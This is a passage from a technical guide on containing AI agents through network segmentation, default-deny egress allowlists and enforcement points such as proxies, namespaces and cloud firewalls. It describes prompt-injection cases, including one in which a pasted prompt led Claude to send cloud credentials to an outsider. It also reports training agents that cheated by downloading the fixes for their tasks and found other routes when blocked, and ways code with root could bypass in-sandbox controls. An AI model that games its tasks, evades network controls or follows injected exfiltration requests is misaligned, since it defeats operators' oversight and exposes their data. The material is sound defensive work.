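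Other tools check only the first address, so a public web page can redirect them to an internal one. An attacker who controls a domain can also use DNS rebinding, returning a public address for the check and then an internal address for the connection. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, discusses reports of both problems in MCP servers. According to the draft, a server that automates a browser may have access to the user's browser profile, in which case the attacker could also use sites where the user is logged in.

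The same address can also be written in several forms, which is partly why Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, needed three rounds of fixes. NIST's *CVE-2026-25580 Detail* (2026) describes the original flaw, which let outsiders make the framework's download function request internal addresses if an application accepted message history from them. Version 1.56.0 added checks meant to block metadata endpoints in all circumstances, but they missed the IPv4 metadata address when it was embedded in an IPv6 address, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026). Version 1.99.0 corrected this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) then reported other IPv6 forms that the correction had missed, and version 1.102.0 covers those.

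The second and third flaws affected far fewer applications than the first because both required a developer to have turned off the block on private addresses for a URL that untrusted input could influence. The third also required a network that translates the unusual address forms, which an ordinary cloud VM's network does not.

A network rule applies to every program on the host and to the destination of the actual connection, after every lookup and redirect. But if the rule only lists forbidden IPv4 addresses and the network translates IPv6 traffic further along, a packet sent to the IPv6 form of a forbidden address can pass the rule and still reach that address. A default-deny policy that covers IPv6 avoids this because it blocks every address that the allowlist omits, including IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address.

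Egress proxies differ in when they check for internal addresses. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains the agents it tests. Its proxy refuses to connect to any private, link-local or loopback address, even if a permitted name resolves to one, so an attacker can't use the proxy to reach these addresses by changing a DNS answer. Docker's sandboxes for agents also block private address ranges by default, but they skip the check for hosts the user has explicitly allowed, to improve performance. An allowed name that resolves to an internal address would get through.

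### Segmentation from coarse to fine

Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. The coarsest method is to put agents in their own cloud account. An administrator who loosens a role or a firewall rule in that account does not loosen it for production systems. However, peering can join networks in different accounts, so a separate account is not in itself a network boundary.

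Putting agent hosts on a separate network with no peering, VPN or private link removes their routes to internal systems. They cannot contact the internal database on any port, even if a firewall rule is wrong or missing. The organisation has to run a second package mirror and log collection system for the agents.

For Ray on Kubernetes, Google Cloud similarly considers namespaces (named groups of resources within one cluster) sufficient only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data. It suggests separate clusters for stronger isolation. Code that an agent writes or downloads is not trusted, so by this standard agents should have their own cluster.

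An administrator can attach traffic rules to a subnet, and the rules cover every machine in it, including any added later. On AWS, they apply only to traffic entering or leaving the subnet, so they don't stop two machines in the same subnet from connecting to each other.

Security groups can separate neighbouring machines, and their rules can refer to another group instead of listing addresses. For example, the database's group could admit only the application servers' group, and the rule would remain correct when the servers' addresses changed. But every internal service needs a correct inbound rule, and a large organisation will probably miss some.

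In Kubernetes, pods can connect to one another by default. A NetworkPolicy restricts the pods it selects. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a connection between two pods must satisfy both the sender's outbound policy and the receiver's inbound policy. Policies can only add permissions, so if one allows a destination, another cannot block it. They have no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces them.

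A NetworkPolicy cannot stop a pod from contacting its own node or services on its own localhost. An agent may therefore be able to reach the node's kubelet directly even under a policy that denies everything, so the kubelet's authentication settings are essential. A pod that uses host networking shares the node's address, and most plugins then do not apply network policies to it. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox provides an admission policy that rejects any sandbox with host networking, because the setting would expose the node's metadata endpoint and localhost services.

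*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes that denies all traffic in both directions by default and gives the agent's pod no route to the API server. The agent can change the cluster only by sending requests to a gateway, so a stolen API token would not be enough to bypass it from that pod.

The finest segmentation separates individual sandboxes. Yan and colleagues fixed the flaw in Amazon's service by requiring a separate token for each sandbox and admitting connections only from the node and the training job's own pods. The network rules are in place before the sandbox's main container starts, and the container cannot change them. Together, the inbound and outbound rules raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds in tests of single sandboxes. The delay seems modest, although production training runs averaged about 26,000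 sandboxes each. The sandboxes still share the node's operating-system kernel, and Yan and colleagues do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour.

METR lets the pods in each test run contact only one another and, if the test requires it, chosen outside destinations. It enforces this on the pods' outbound traffic and warns that the shared namespace is not a boundary. Other workloads in the cluster should therefore have their own inbound rules, in case a sandbox starts without its restrictions.

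### The example network before and after

The company in the example could segment its network without moving the agent VM. Ordered rules on the VM's subnet, 10.20.4.0/24, would allow connections to the package mirror on port 443, block the three private address ranges, and then allow everything else. The database and the other internal machines would also accept connections only from security groups that exclude the VM.

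| Destination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror, 10.20.8.10 | Every open port | Port 443 only |
| Internal database, 10.20.12.30 | Reachable if it accepts the connection | Blocked at both ends |
| Other subnets in 10.20.0.0/16 | Any machine that accepts the connection | Blocked at both ends |
| Other machines in 10.20.4.0/24 | Any machine that accepts the connection | Blocked by their own inbound rules |
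| Peered networks | Any machine with a route that accepts the connection | Blocked by the subnet rules |
| Services on the VM's localhost | Reachable | Reachable |
| Metadata endpoint | Reachable | Reachable, but with no role to expose |
| DNS resolver | Reachable | Reachable |
| Model API and the rest of the internet | Reachable | Reachable |

The rules block connections at both ends so that a mistake at one end doesn't give the agent access. If someone adds a database and forgets its inbound rule, the subnet rules still keep the agent out. If someone loosens the subnet rules, the existing database still refuses the connection.

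AWS's subnet rules do not track connections, so a block on the private ranges also stops the VM's replies to administrators who connect from inside the company. Those administrators need an exception or a different way in. Moving the VM to a separate network without peering would make most of these rules unnecessary, but the company would have to supply a second package mirror.

### An agent that needs one internal database

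Sometimes the agent's task depends on a system that segmentation would cut off. Suppose the coding agent must read records in the database at 10.20.12.30 to investigate a bug. The easiest solution is to open the database's port to the VM and give the agent a password, but the agent could then do anything the database account permits. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an experiment by Pedro and colleagues in which a chatbot's account could use every table and run any kind of statement. Outsiders could extract data by asking for it in ordinary language, and attackers could get around prompts that forbade destructive statements.

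A narrow gateway is safer. This small service accepts a few kinds of request, runs the database queries itself and returns only the necessary fields. In the example, it might take a customer number and return that account's recent errors, without the name or payment details. The network rules would let the VM reach the gateway at one address and port but still block the database. Redis similarly advises that untrusted clients go through a layer that validates their input and chooses the operations.

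A gateway can still disclose too much if it does not check who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed. It gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses, and because the order numbers followed a pattern, a visitor could guess one after another. The gateway needs to identify the user the agent is working for, return only records that this user may see, and limit the number of lookups.

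The database should also require a login, and only the gateway should hold the password. The agent host needs a credential for the gateway. Any code on the host can probably read that credential, so it should allow only the requests the gateway supports.

A gateway with fixed requests is too restrictive for work such as open-ended data analysis, where the model has to write its own queries. Programmers usually protect against malicious input by fixing the query's structure in advance, but that is insufficient when the model supplies the structure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database role, a list of permitted tables, and software that parses each query and rejects destructive ones. A copy of the database without its sensitive columns would reduce the risk further, since read-only access prevents damage to the records but not their disclosure.

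Administrators should confirm what a read permission allows before relying on it. Kubernetes warns that "get" permission on the kubelet resource nodes/proxy is enough to run commands in any container on the node.

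## Default-deny policies and allowlists

The subnet rules in the segmented example network end with a rule that allows all traffic not already blocked. They keep the agent VM away from the internal database, but a manipulated agent could still send the company's source code to any public address. A default-deny policy changes the last rule to block all traffic that earlier rules do not explicitly allow.

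Every egress policy has a default action for connections that no rule matches. A default-deny policy blocks them, and the destinations its rules permit are the allowlist. A blocklist allows unmatched connections, so its author must name every destination the agent should not reach.

Product labels can be misleading. Docker's March 2026 documentation used "allowlist mode" for a policy that allowed all traffic except to listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for one that blocked all traffic except to listed destinations. An administrator can avoid confusion by testing how a product handles a request that matches no rule.

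### A destination nobody foresaw

In March 2026, Docker's sandboxes for agents used a blocklist by default. It covered the private, loopback and link-local ranges in both IPv4 and IPv6 but omitted 100.64.0.0/10. Internet providers use this block for addresses shared between customers, and the VPN product Tailscale assigns addresses from it to the machines it connects. Seznam's *Network isolation* describes a container for agents that does block this range.

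If a developer who uses such a sandbox later installs Tailscale on the same laptop, the agent can contact web services on colleagues' machines without any change to the policy, because the sandbox's web requests leave from the laptop. Under default-deny, requests to those services would match no rule and fail.

Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice than mistakes in a blocklist, because a missing allowlist entry stops somebody's work and they report it. When a blocklist is missing an entry, everything appears to work until an agent or an attacker uses the gap.

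### When two rules match the same request

Consider a policy that denies \*.example.com and allows api.example.com. Both rules match a request to api.example.com, and products resolve the conflict in different ways.

An ordered policy applies the first rule that matches, so the order of the rules can change the result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe using such a policy while training teams of AI agents. Docker's March 2026 version instead applied the most specific rule, so it would have allowed an API request that matched both a specific allow rule and a broader deny rule. The current version, described in Docker's *Local policy*, blocks that request because a deny rule takes priority over any allow rule. A developer who carried both rules over from the old version would therefore cut the agent off from the API.

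Giving deny rules priority suits large organisations. Docker's *Policy concepts* explains that no team can override an organisation-wide deny rule, but this also means nobody can make exceptions. If the company in the example denied 10.0.0.0/8, it would also block its package mirror at 10.20.8.10, and no allow rule could restore access. It would have to leave the private ranges out of its deny rules and rely on the default to block them.

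### What a rule can match

The simplest rules match an address range and a port. They work well for internal systems, whose addresses the company controls, and for outside services with their own block of addresses. Rig Research's *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026), a plan for agents on Google's Kubernetes service, allows traffic to Anthropic's API by permitting a single range, 160.79.104.0/21, which holds 2,048 addresses.

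Address rules are less suitable for most public services. GitHub publishes its current addresses, and Rig Research suggests copying the list into the policy and refreshing it every quarter, by hand or with a scheduled job. Between refreshes, the policy may block a new GitHub address and still allow an old one that now belongs to someone else.

Many websites use content delivery networks, which serve many unrelated customers from the same machines, so a rule that allows a documentation site by its IP address may also allow thousands of other sites. Vercel recommends domain rules for services whose addresses change or serve many customers.

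A domain rule matches the domain name the agent requested. Packet headers identify the destination only by IP address, so the enforcement point has to get the name from the DNS lookup or the request.

Wildcards let one rule cover many names, but their meaning varies. In Docker's current rules, `*.example.com` covers one level, so it matches `api.example.com` but not `v2.api.example.com`. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy in which the same pattern matches names at any depth. Neither matches `example.com` itself.

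Wildcards can also cover services that the administrator never considered. Docker warns that some entries in its own default list, such as \*.googleapis.com, cover many services beyond AI APIs. An August 2026 version of Docker's *Local policy* states that the default list also allows \*.blob.core.windows.net, the domain for files stored in Azure. Every Azure customer's storage has a name under that domain, so the rule allows access to an attacker's storage account as well as the company's own. A company that needs only one account should allow that account's full name instead.

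Some products can also match the method and path of a web request. For example, a Docker rule can let an agent read from an API without writing to it. If this is the only rule for a host, Docker denies every other method and path there, whereas a rule that allows the host without naming a method permits all of them. To apply such rules, the enforcement point must inspect encrypted connections, and Docker blocks connections it cannot inspect. Allowing only GET requests reduces the risk but does not make access read-only, as the deletions in TicketOracle showed.

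Rules can also depend on which program opens the connection. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to control which external APIs* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox whose policies pair a list of destinations with a list of programs that may contact them. A policy could let Git connect to a code host but block a Python script from connecting to the same address. This helps against a malicious package that makes its own connections, but less against a manipulated agent, which can run Git. If the list includes the Python interpreter, any Python script the agent writes can contact the listed destinations.

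### A policy for the example network

The following policy would suit the coding agent in the example. An egress proxy applies the rules in order and acts on the first match.

| Order | Decision | Destination | Port | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | 10.20.8.10, the package mirror | 443 | Any |
| 2 | Deny | Private, loopback and link-local ranges, IPv4 and IPv6 | Any | Any |
| 3 | Allow | api.model.example, the model API | 443 | Any |
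| 4 | Allow | docs.python.org | 443 | GET |
| Default | Deny | Everything else | Any | Any |

Four requests show how it works.

1. The agent installs a library from the package mirror. Rule 1 allows the connection. This rule has to come before rule 2 because the mirror has a private address.
2. An injected instruction leads the agent to connect to the database at 10.20.12.30. Rule 2 blocks it.
3. A malicious package tries to send an access token to docs.python.org in a POST request, the usual method for submitting data. Rule 4 matches the host but not the method, so the default blocks the request.
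4. The agent follows a link from the documentation to a programmer's blog. No rule matches, so the default blocks a page that was probably harmless and might have helped.

Rule 2 is useful even though the default would block private addresses anyway. The proxy, like METR's, also applies the rule to the address each permitted name resolves to. The rule also keeps the private ranges blocked if someone later adds a broad allow rule below it.

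The policy has no rule for DNS because the proxy looks up names itself. A host that looks up its own names needs access to a resolver, and a default-deny policy without a rule allowing that access blocks every destination the agent contacts by name. The policy does not secure the metadata endpoint, so the VM should still have no role attached.

### Building the list

Few administrators can predict every destination an agent needs, so they usually have to watch what it does. One method is to use an audit mode, like the one in Zarov and colleagues' proxy, which records what the policy would deny without blocking anything.

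A log-only period gives no protection. If an injected instruction or a malicious package makes a connection during that time, the destination appears in the log beside the legitimate ones, and an administrator who turns the whole log into an allowlist will permit it permanently. Someone needs to review each entry, find out which program made the request and why, and see whether a narrower rule would do. The log also covers only the tasks the agent ran during that period, so a quarterly job may fail the first time it runs under the enforced policy.

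The alternative is to block from the start and add hosts to the allowlist as they prove necessary. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* suggests starting with Docker's default-deny preset and widening it deliberately. Docker's March 2026 log suited this method because it listed each blocked host, the rule responsible and the number of attempts. Blocking from the start interrupts more work than a log-only period, but it is better for an agent that can read secrets.

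Docker now also holds any request that matches no rule and asks the developer to approve the destination. An approved destination stays allowed until someone removes the rule, so a site approved for one task stays open during later ones, including tasks in which the agent reads hostile text. Administrators should review these approvals from time to time and delete those that nobody needs.

Presets save administrators from finding common destinations themselves. Docker's "Balanced" preset covers AI providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and cloud services, among others. Zarov and colleagues have separate presets for individual registries (the public collections from which programmers install packages), including those for Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. Separate presets are safer because an agent that writes Python doesn't need the Go registry.

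An agent may not need a registry. Rig Research recommends installing dependencies in the agent's image (the template from which its container starts) and blocking the JavaScript registry, npm, at the network level. This also stops the agent from installing a malicious package released an hour ago. However, someone has to rebuild the image whenever the agent needs a new library.

### Separate policies for setup, work and grading

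An agent host needs different network access at different stages of a task. Setting up a software project may require cloning a repository and installing packages, while the work itself may require only the model API. A single policy for both stages has to permit everything that either one needs. Vercel suggests installing dependencies during trusted setup, then removing registry access before any generated code runs.

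Zarov and colleagues built such a system because their agents were cheating. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in 147 environments, many of which asked agents to fix a bug in open-source software. The real fix was often available online. Agents could also find it in the version history inside the sandbox until the researchers removed that history. In a later audit of one environment, agents had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the rest scored 0.05.

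The researchers could not always disconnect the sandboxes, because setup needed the network. Instead, they gave each sandbox its own policy, which could change while it was running. Setup ran under one policy, and the environment switched to a tighter one before the agent's first command. Grading could have broader access again if it needed it.

The proxy confirms the policy switch only after it has closed every connection opened under the old policy, including those still waiting for a reply. Otherwise, an agent's program could keep using a connection left open from setup. The cloud firewalls described earlier lack this protection because they apply changed rules only to new connections.

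Allowing a package registry could also let an agent find the answer. Go's public module service supplies any later commit of a project as if it were a released version, so an agent could get the fix without contacting GitHub. Copies of the project under other owners' names also contained the fix. Zarov and colleagues therefore placed deny rules for the project and its copies before the rules that allow the Go registry. For machine-learning tasks, they allowed model downloads from Hugging Face but denied dataset downloads.

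The researchers were trying to contain agents seeking a higher score, which is a different threat from data theft, but the agents' behaviour is relevant to both. When the researchers closed one route, the agents often found another, and rules that blocked only the obvious host would have missed the registry. It is also easier to write a tight policy for one stage of one task than for everything an agent might do.

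### What a strict policy costs

Davidovich and colleagues at Accomplish AI measured how much security restrictions reduce coding agents' performance. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling old software or configuring a web server. Each of 12 models attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

- The control policy gave the agent administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system.
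- The non-root policy removed only the administrator rights.
- The strict policy also restricted the network, made most of the file system read-only, and removed the remaining ways for a program to gain privileges.

The strict policy sent all traffic through a default-deny proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains, which the researchers adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The list covers package registries, code hosts, container registries, operating-system downloads and cloud services. The researchers also allowed the address each agent program needed to contact its vendor. The proxy always blocked the metadata endpoint and private address ranges, and it rechecked the IP address each allowed domain resolved to. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. Requests to blocked domains returned an ordinary 403 error, and connections that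 bypassed the proxy failed.

The researchers added no domains to help with particular tasks. The benchmark's official solutions used 30 domains in total, and the allowlist contained only 9 of them.

| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, strict | Change in cost, control to strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23% |
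| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +31% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +36% |
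| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |

Every model succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose far more than any other model's.

Most of the loss came from removing the agents' administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 models, success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% under the non-root policy. The strict policy's network allowlist, read-only file system and extra privilege limits together lowered it by only about 2 more points, to 59.4%. Four models did slightly better under the strict policy than under the non-root one, which suggests that differences of this size are partly chance.

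That figure does not isolate the allowlist's effect. The researchers did not test the network restriction separately, and a task's failure for lack of administrator rights could hide a failure the network restriction would also have caused. Their analysis of individual tasks found that the strict policy made seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Six required writing to a protected directory, and one needed a file available only from Hugging Face, which was not on the allowlist.

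In another 32 tasks, the official solution stopped working, but the researchers found a different one that complied with the policy. Network restrictions were the only obstacle to the official solution in six of these tasks and one of several in 11. In the other 15, file or privilege restrictions blocked it. Agents could often get around a blocked site by finding the same material elsewhere, for instance by downloading software from an allowlisted Ubuntu server when a Debian server was blocked.

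The network restriction had a larger effect on how the agents behaved. Of the 2,051 strict-policy runs with complete logs, 500 hit at least one network block, 283 hit a privilege block and 158 hit a file-system block. Runs that hit a network block averaged 10.5 network blocks each, and one had 171. The researchers estimate that 62% of blocked network requests went to a destination already blocked in the same run. Some of these repeat requests were probably automatic, since package installers retry failed downloads without the model's involvement.

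The agents seldom gave up under the restrictions. Among the 82 tasks that remained possible, the share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. To see why costs rose, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on each of two tasks and read all 200 restricted runs. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source or looking for substitute data.

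In 13 runs of the task that needed the Hugging Face file, the agent submitted the exact expected answer anyway. The researchers describe one run in which it had never obtained the data. They suspect the model had memorised the answer but could not confirm this. A blocked agent may still return a confident result, so whoever checks its work should also look at the log of refused requests.

Before deploying an agent, an organisation could run its existing builds and tests under a proposed policy and expect the agent to have trouble mainly where those fail. Average success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%, on the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked under the strict policy, but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a new solution.

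### Whether strict lists stay strict

Critics of default-deny policies argue either that a strict allowlist makes an agent useless or that people widen the list until it protects very little.

*Permission Denied* is fairly good evidence against the first, at least for coding. The network alone ruled out one task in 89, even though nobody had fitted the list to the tasks. But it ruled out so few partly because the list was broad, with 205 domains, some of them wildcards. Two of the researchers' own substitute solutions depended on \*.amazonaws.com, which covers file storage belonging to Amazon's customers. One used it to download a language model whose usual source, Hugging Face, was blocked, and the other to download protein data. A policy with four rules, like the one for the example network, would probably interfere much more with the same tasks. Davidovich and colleagues also measured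 only how much the restrictions interfered with the tasks, not whether they would stop an attack.

The second objection is stronger. Docker has added broad storage domains to its preset, and its approvals last until someone removes them. People have a reason to add an entry when their work stops, but few have any reason to delete it later.

The policy in *Permission Denied* blocked private ranges and the metadata endpoint regardless of which domains were on the allowlist. Under such a policy, each public domain added to the list weakens protection against data leaving for the internet, but internal systems and credentials remain protected.

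Even a broad allowlist is better than none. Pirch and colleagues attacked four personal agents, set up with their recommended defaults where possible, and could make three of them fetch any web address. The fourth, NVIDIA's OpenClaw wrapper NemoClaw, filters all of the agent's network traffic. IronClaw had an allowlist for some of its tools, but the fetch still succeeded. All four agents sent unauthorised messages to outsiders, because they needed access to the messaging service.

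It makes sense to keep the internal rules strict for every agent and to vary the allowlist of public destinations with the data each agent can read. An agent that works on open-source code can have a long list at little risk, but one that reads customer records should have a short list, even if some of its tasks fail.

### Defaults on current platforms

Many users will keep their platform's default settings. The table compares three platforms, with two entries for Docker because its default changed during 2026. It draws on Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*, Docker's *Default security posture* and the Docker and NVIDIA documents discussed above. GKE is Google's Kubernetes service.

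| Platform and date of documentation | Public internet | Private ranges | Metadata endpoint | Who can change the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKE Agent Sandbox, September 2026 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Anyone who can edit the sandbox template |
| Docker sandboxes, March 2026 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | The developer |
| Docker sandboxes, November 2026 | Blocked unless a rule allows it | Blocked unless a rule allows it | Blocked unless a rule allows it | The developer, or the organisation if it enforces a policy |
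| NVIDIA OpenShell, March 2026 | Blocked unless the policy lists it | Blocked unless the policy lists it | Blocked unless the policy lists it | Anyone who can send the sandbox a new policy |

Coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict network access, according to Mayagentic, a vendor that quotes both companies' documentation. OpenAI's Codex blocks internet access by default while the agent works, and a user who turns access on has to choose an allowlist. Anthropic's Claude Code sends traffic through a proxy with an allowlist for each project.

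Google's default protects internal systems and credentials and blocks the cluster's internal DNS, but it lets the agent send data anywhere on the public internet. Users who want default-deny have to write their own network policy in the sandbox template. If a sandbox needs its own cloud role, the user has to reopen the metadata endpoint.

The "Blocked" entries for Docker and OpenShell depend on the rules people add. Docker asks new users to choose a preset, and one preset, "Open", allows all TCP traffic. Optional packages called kits can also add allow rules, which apply even under the strictest preset. An organisation can prevent both by enforcing a central policy, under which only the organisation's rules can open access. Developers can still tighten that policy with their own deny rules.

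## Where the policy is enforced

The four-rule policy for the coding agent has no effect until some component, called the enforcement point, blocks the forbidden connections. The test of an enforcement point is whether the agent, or any code it runs, can change or bypass it, because the agent could then reach everything the policy denies.

Where to enforce the policy depends on how much of the system the agent controls. The agent may run under an ordinary user account, or it may have root (the Linux administrator account) inside its sandbox, often because it needs to install software. In the worst case, it escapes and gains root on the computer or VM that runs the sandbox.

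### A scale for strength

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* is an open scheme for comparing sandboxes. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary, and rates the strength of each from 0 to 4. The network examples below come from a fuller version of its scoring text, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*.

| Score | Name | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing restricts the agent | Open network |
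| 1 | Cooperative | The agent's code can ignore or reverse the restriction | Proxy settings in environment variables |
| 2 | Software-enforced | Code in the sandbox cannot get around it, but an operator outside can change it | A decrypting proxy to which a firewall redirects all traffic |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The operating-system kernel applies it, and nobody can loosen it during the session | A packet filter in the kernel |
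| 4 | Structural | The thing an attacker would need does not exist in the sandbox | No network device |

A separate score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine-grained the control is. A sandbox with no network device gets 4 for strength but 1 for granularity, because its network is entirely off. Each layer also gets its own score, so E2B's sandboxes get 4 for isolating the agent's code from the underlying machine but 2 for their network boundary.

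The scale's terms are useful, but its product scores are weak evidence. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and points out that nearly all its product scores come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. The definition of level 3 also conflicts with its examples. The scoring text gives a 3 to iptables, the traditional Linux firewall, yet an administrator can change iptables rules at any time.

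### Instructions and proxy settings

A prompt instruction to contact only certain addresses works if the model follows it. Models have become much better at resisting injected text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

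Training helps less when the harmful request comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that asked Claude to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and here the user appeared to have made the request. Instructions in the prompt also have no effect on the code in a malicious package.

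Environment variables such as HTTP_PROXY tell programs to send their web requests to a proxy. Most programs comply, but nothing forces them to. In *Connection Escrow*, Gopalakrishna (2026) tested this on a small Kubernetes cluster by pointing a pod's HTTP_PROXY variable at a proxy that refused everything. An ordinary web request failed, but a program that opened its own connection reached the forbidden service and delivered its data. When the same restriction was enforced in the kernel, both attempts failed. simedw still sets the variables in production sandboxes, but only to help programs find the proxy.

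### Firewalls inside the sandbox

A firewall inside the sandbox can force programs to use the proxy. Davidovich and colleagues did this for the strict policy in their benchmark. The proxy listened on the loopback address, and a firewall rule for the agent's user account rejected all traffic not sent through the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent started.

The rule works only if the agent lacks root. Gopalakrishna points out that an agent with root in its container could start a process under another account, which the rule would not cover. In a VM, root can normally delete the rule. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, and a container can have root without CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for changing network settings. simedw's design assumes that the sandbox lacks this capability.

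However, taking away root lowered agents' success rates in that benchmark. Enforcing the policy outside the sandbox lets an agent keep root without giving it control of the network.

### Network namespaces

A network namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. If the namespace contains only a loopback interface, its programs cannot contact anything outside. The operator can then add one exit to a proxy. agent-sandbox, a tool designed to work on shared research computers (not the Kubernetes project of the same name), uses a namespace by default. According to its documentation, a compromised process cannot widen the policy from inside.

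In *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents on one machine, network traffic leaves each sandbox through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer. Each sandbox can see the other agents' sockets, so every connection must present a random token that belongs to that sandbox. Without this check, an agent could use the proxy under another agent's identity and get that agent's permissions.

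Docker's "internal" networks offer a similar arrangement with less work, but simedw found several gaps. Containers on such a network still have a DNS resolver and can reach every open port on the proxy's container. They may also be able to reach IPv6 destinations and services on the host machine.

Root inside an ordinary namespace can change the sandbox's own network settings but cannot create a new way out. This no longer holds if the operator runs the container in privileged mode or lets it use the host's network.

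### Enforcement on the underlying machine

simedw closed Docker's gaps with firewall rules on the underlying machine. Each agent run gets its own virtual network, from which the firewall permits connections to one address and port, those of the proxy. Another rule blocks all other services on the machine itself, and IPv6 is off.

Gopalakrishna's system uses a small program in the kernel that covers every process in a pod, whatever account it runs under. The program holds each new TCP connection before the first packet leaves and requests a decision from a verifier in another container. If no decision arrives before a deadline, the connection fails. The check added a median of 4.3 milliseconds in tests on a single machine, which is negligible compared with the seconds an agent's tool calls can take. Someone with root access on the node can remove the program, but root access in the container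 isn't enough. The prototype handles only IPv4, so an operator would need to block IPv6 separately.

A VM allows a simpler boundary. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) runs each agent job in a VM with no network card. The VM can communicate only through vsock, a direct channel to the underlying machine, where a proxy receives the agent's requests. Anthropic's desktop product Claude Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms around its VM. Two of them operate outside the VM's kernel and would still work if an agent gained root in the VM.

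### The cloud network

An agent with root on the underlying machine can change or remove all the controls described so far. A firewall in the cloud network still works because it is outside that machine, but it cannot block loopback connections and usually exempts the metadata endpoint. The machine's role must lack permission to edit firewall rules, or the agent could change them through the cloud's API.

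The following table summarises who can defeat each control. The strength scores apply the taxonomy's definitions where it does not rate an arrangement itself.

| Enforcement point | Agent with an ordinary account | Agent with root in the sandbox | Agent with root on the underlying machine | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable | 1 |
| Proxy variables | Avoidable | Avoidable | Avoidable | 1 |
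| Firewall inside the sandbox | Holds | Usually fails | Fails | 3, but 1 if the agent can change it |
| Network namespace with one exit | Holds | Holds unless the container is privileged | Fails | 3 |
| Firewall or network layer on the underlying machine | Holds | Holds | Fails | 3 |
| VM with no network card | Holds | Holds | Fails | 4 |
| Cloud network's firewall | Holds | Holds | Holds | 2 |

The cloud firewall scores only 2 because an operator can change its rules, but it is the only control in the table that still works after an agent gains root on the underlying machine. The scale leaves out how much of the system an agent must take over before a control fails, which matters more for network policy than what the scale measures.

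In the example network, the company should run the egress proxy on its own VM, say at 10.20.6.5. The agent VM's security group would then need only one outbound rule, for the proxy's address and port. The cloud firewall would block all other outbound traffic that it filters, even if the agent had root on its VM. If the proxy ran on the agent's VM, the firewall would have to let that VM contact the internet and could not distinguish the proxy's connections from the agent's.

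### One HTTPS request through a proxy

HTTPS is the web protocol HTTP encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security). Suppose the agent requests a page over HTTPS from docs.python.org, which the example policy allows. Ghosh's proxy would handle the request as follows.

1. The agent's program sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which asks for a tunnel to docs.python.org on port 443. The program does not look up the address itself.
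2. The proxy finds the name on its allowlist and looks up the address. It refuses private, loopback, link-local and metadata addresses, even for a permitted name.
3. A separate program called the signer, which the agent cannot reach, approves or refuses the connection and records its decision.
4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked, which prevents DNS rebinding.
5. The agent's program begins the TLS handshake. Its opening message, the ClientHello, normally shows the server's name unencrypted. The proxy passes the message on only if that name matches the one in the CONNECT request.
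6. If the proxy does not decrypt this site's traffic, it relays the encrypted data in both directions. If it does, it presents its own certificate for docs.python.org, reads the request and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

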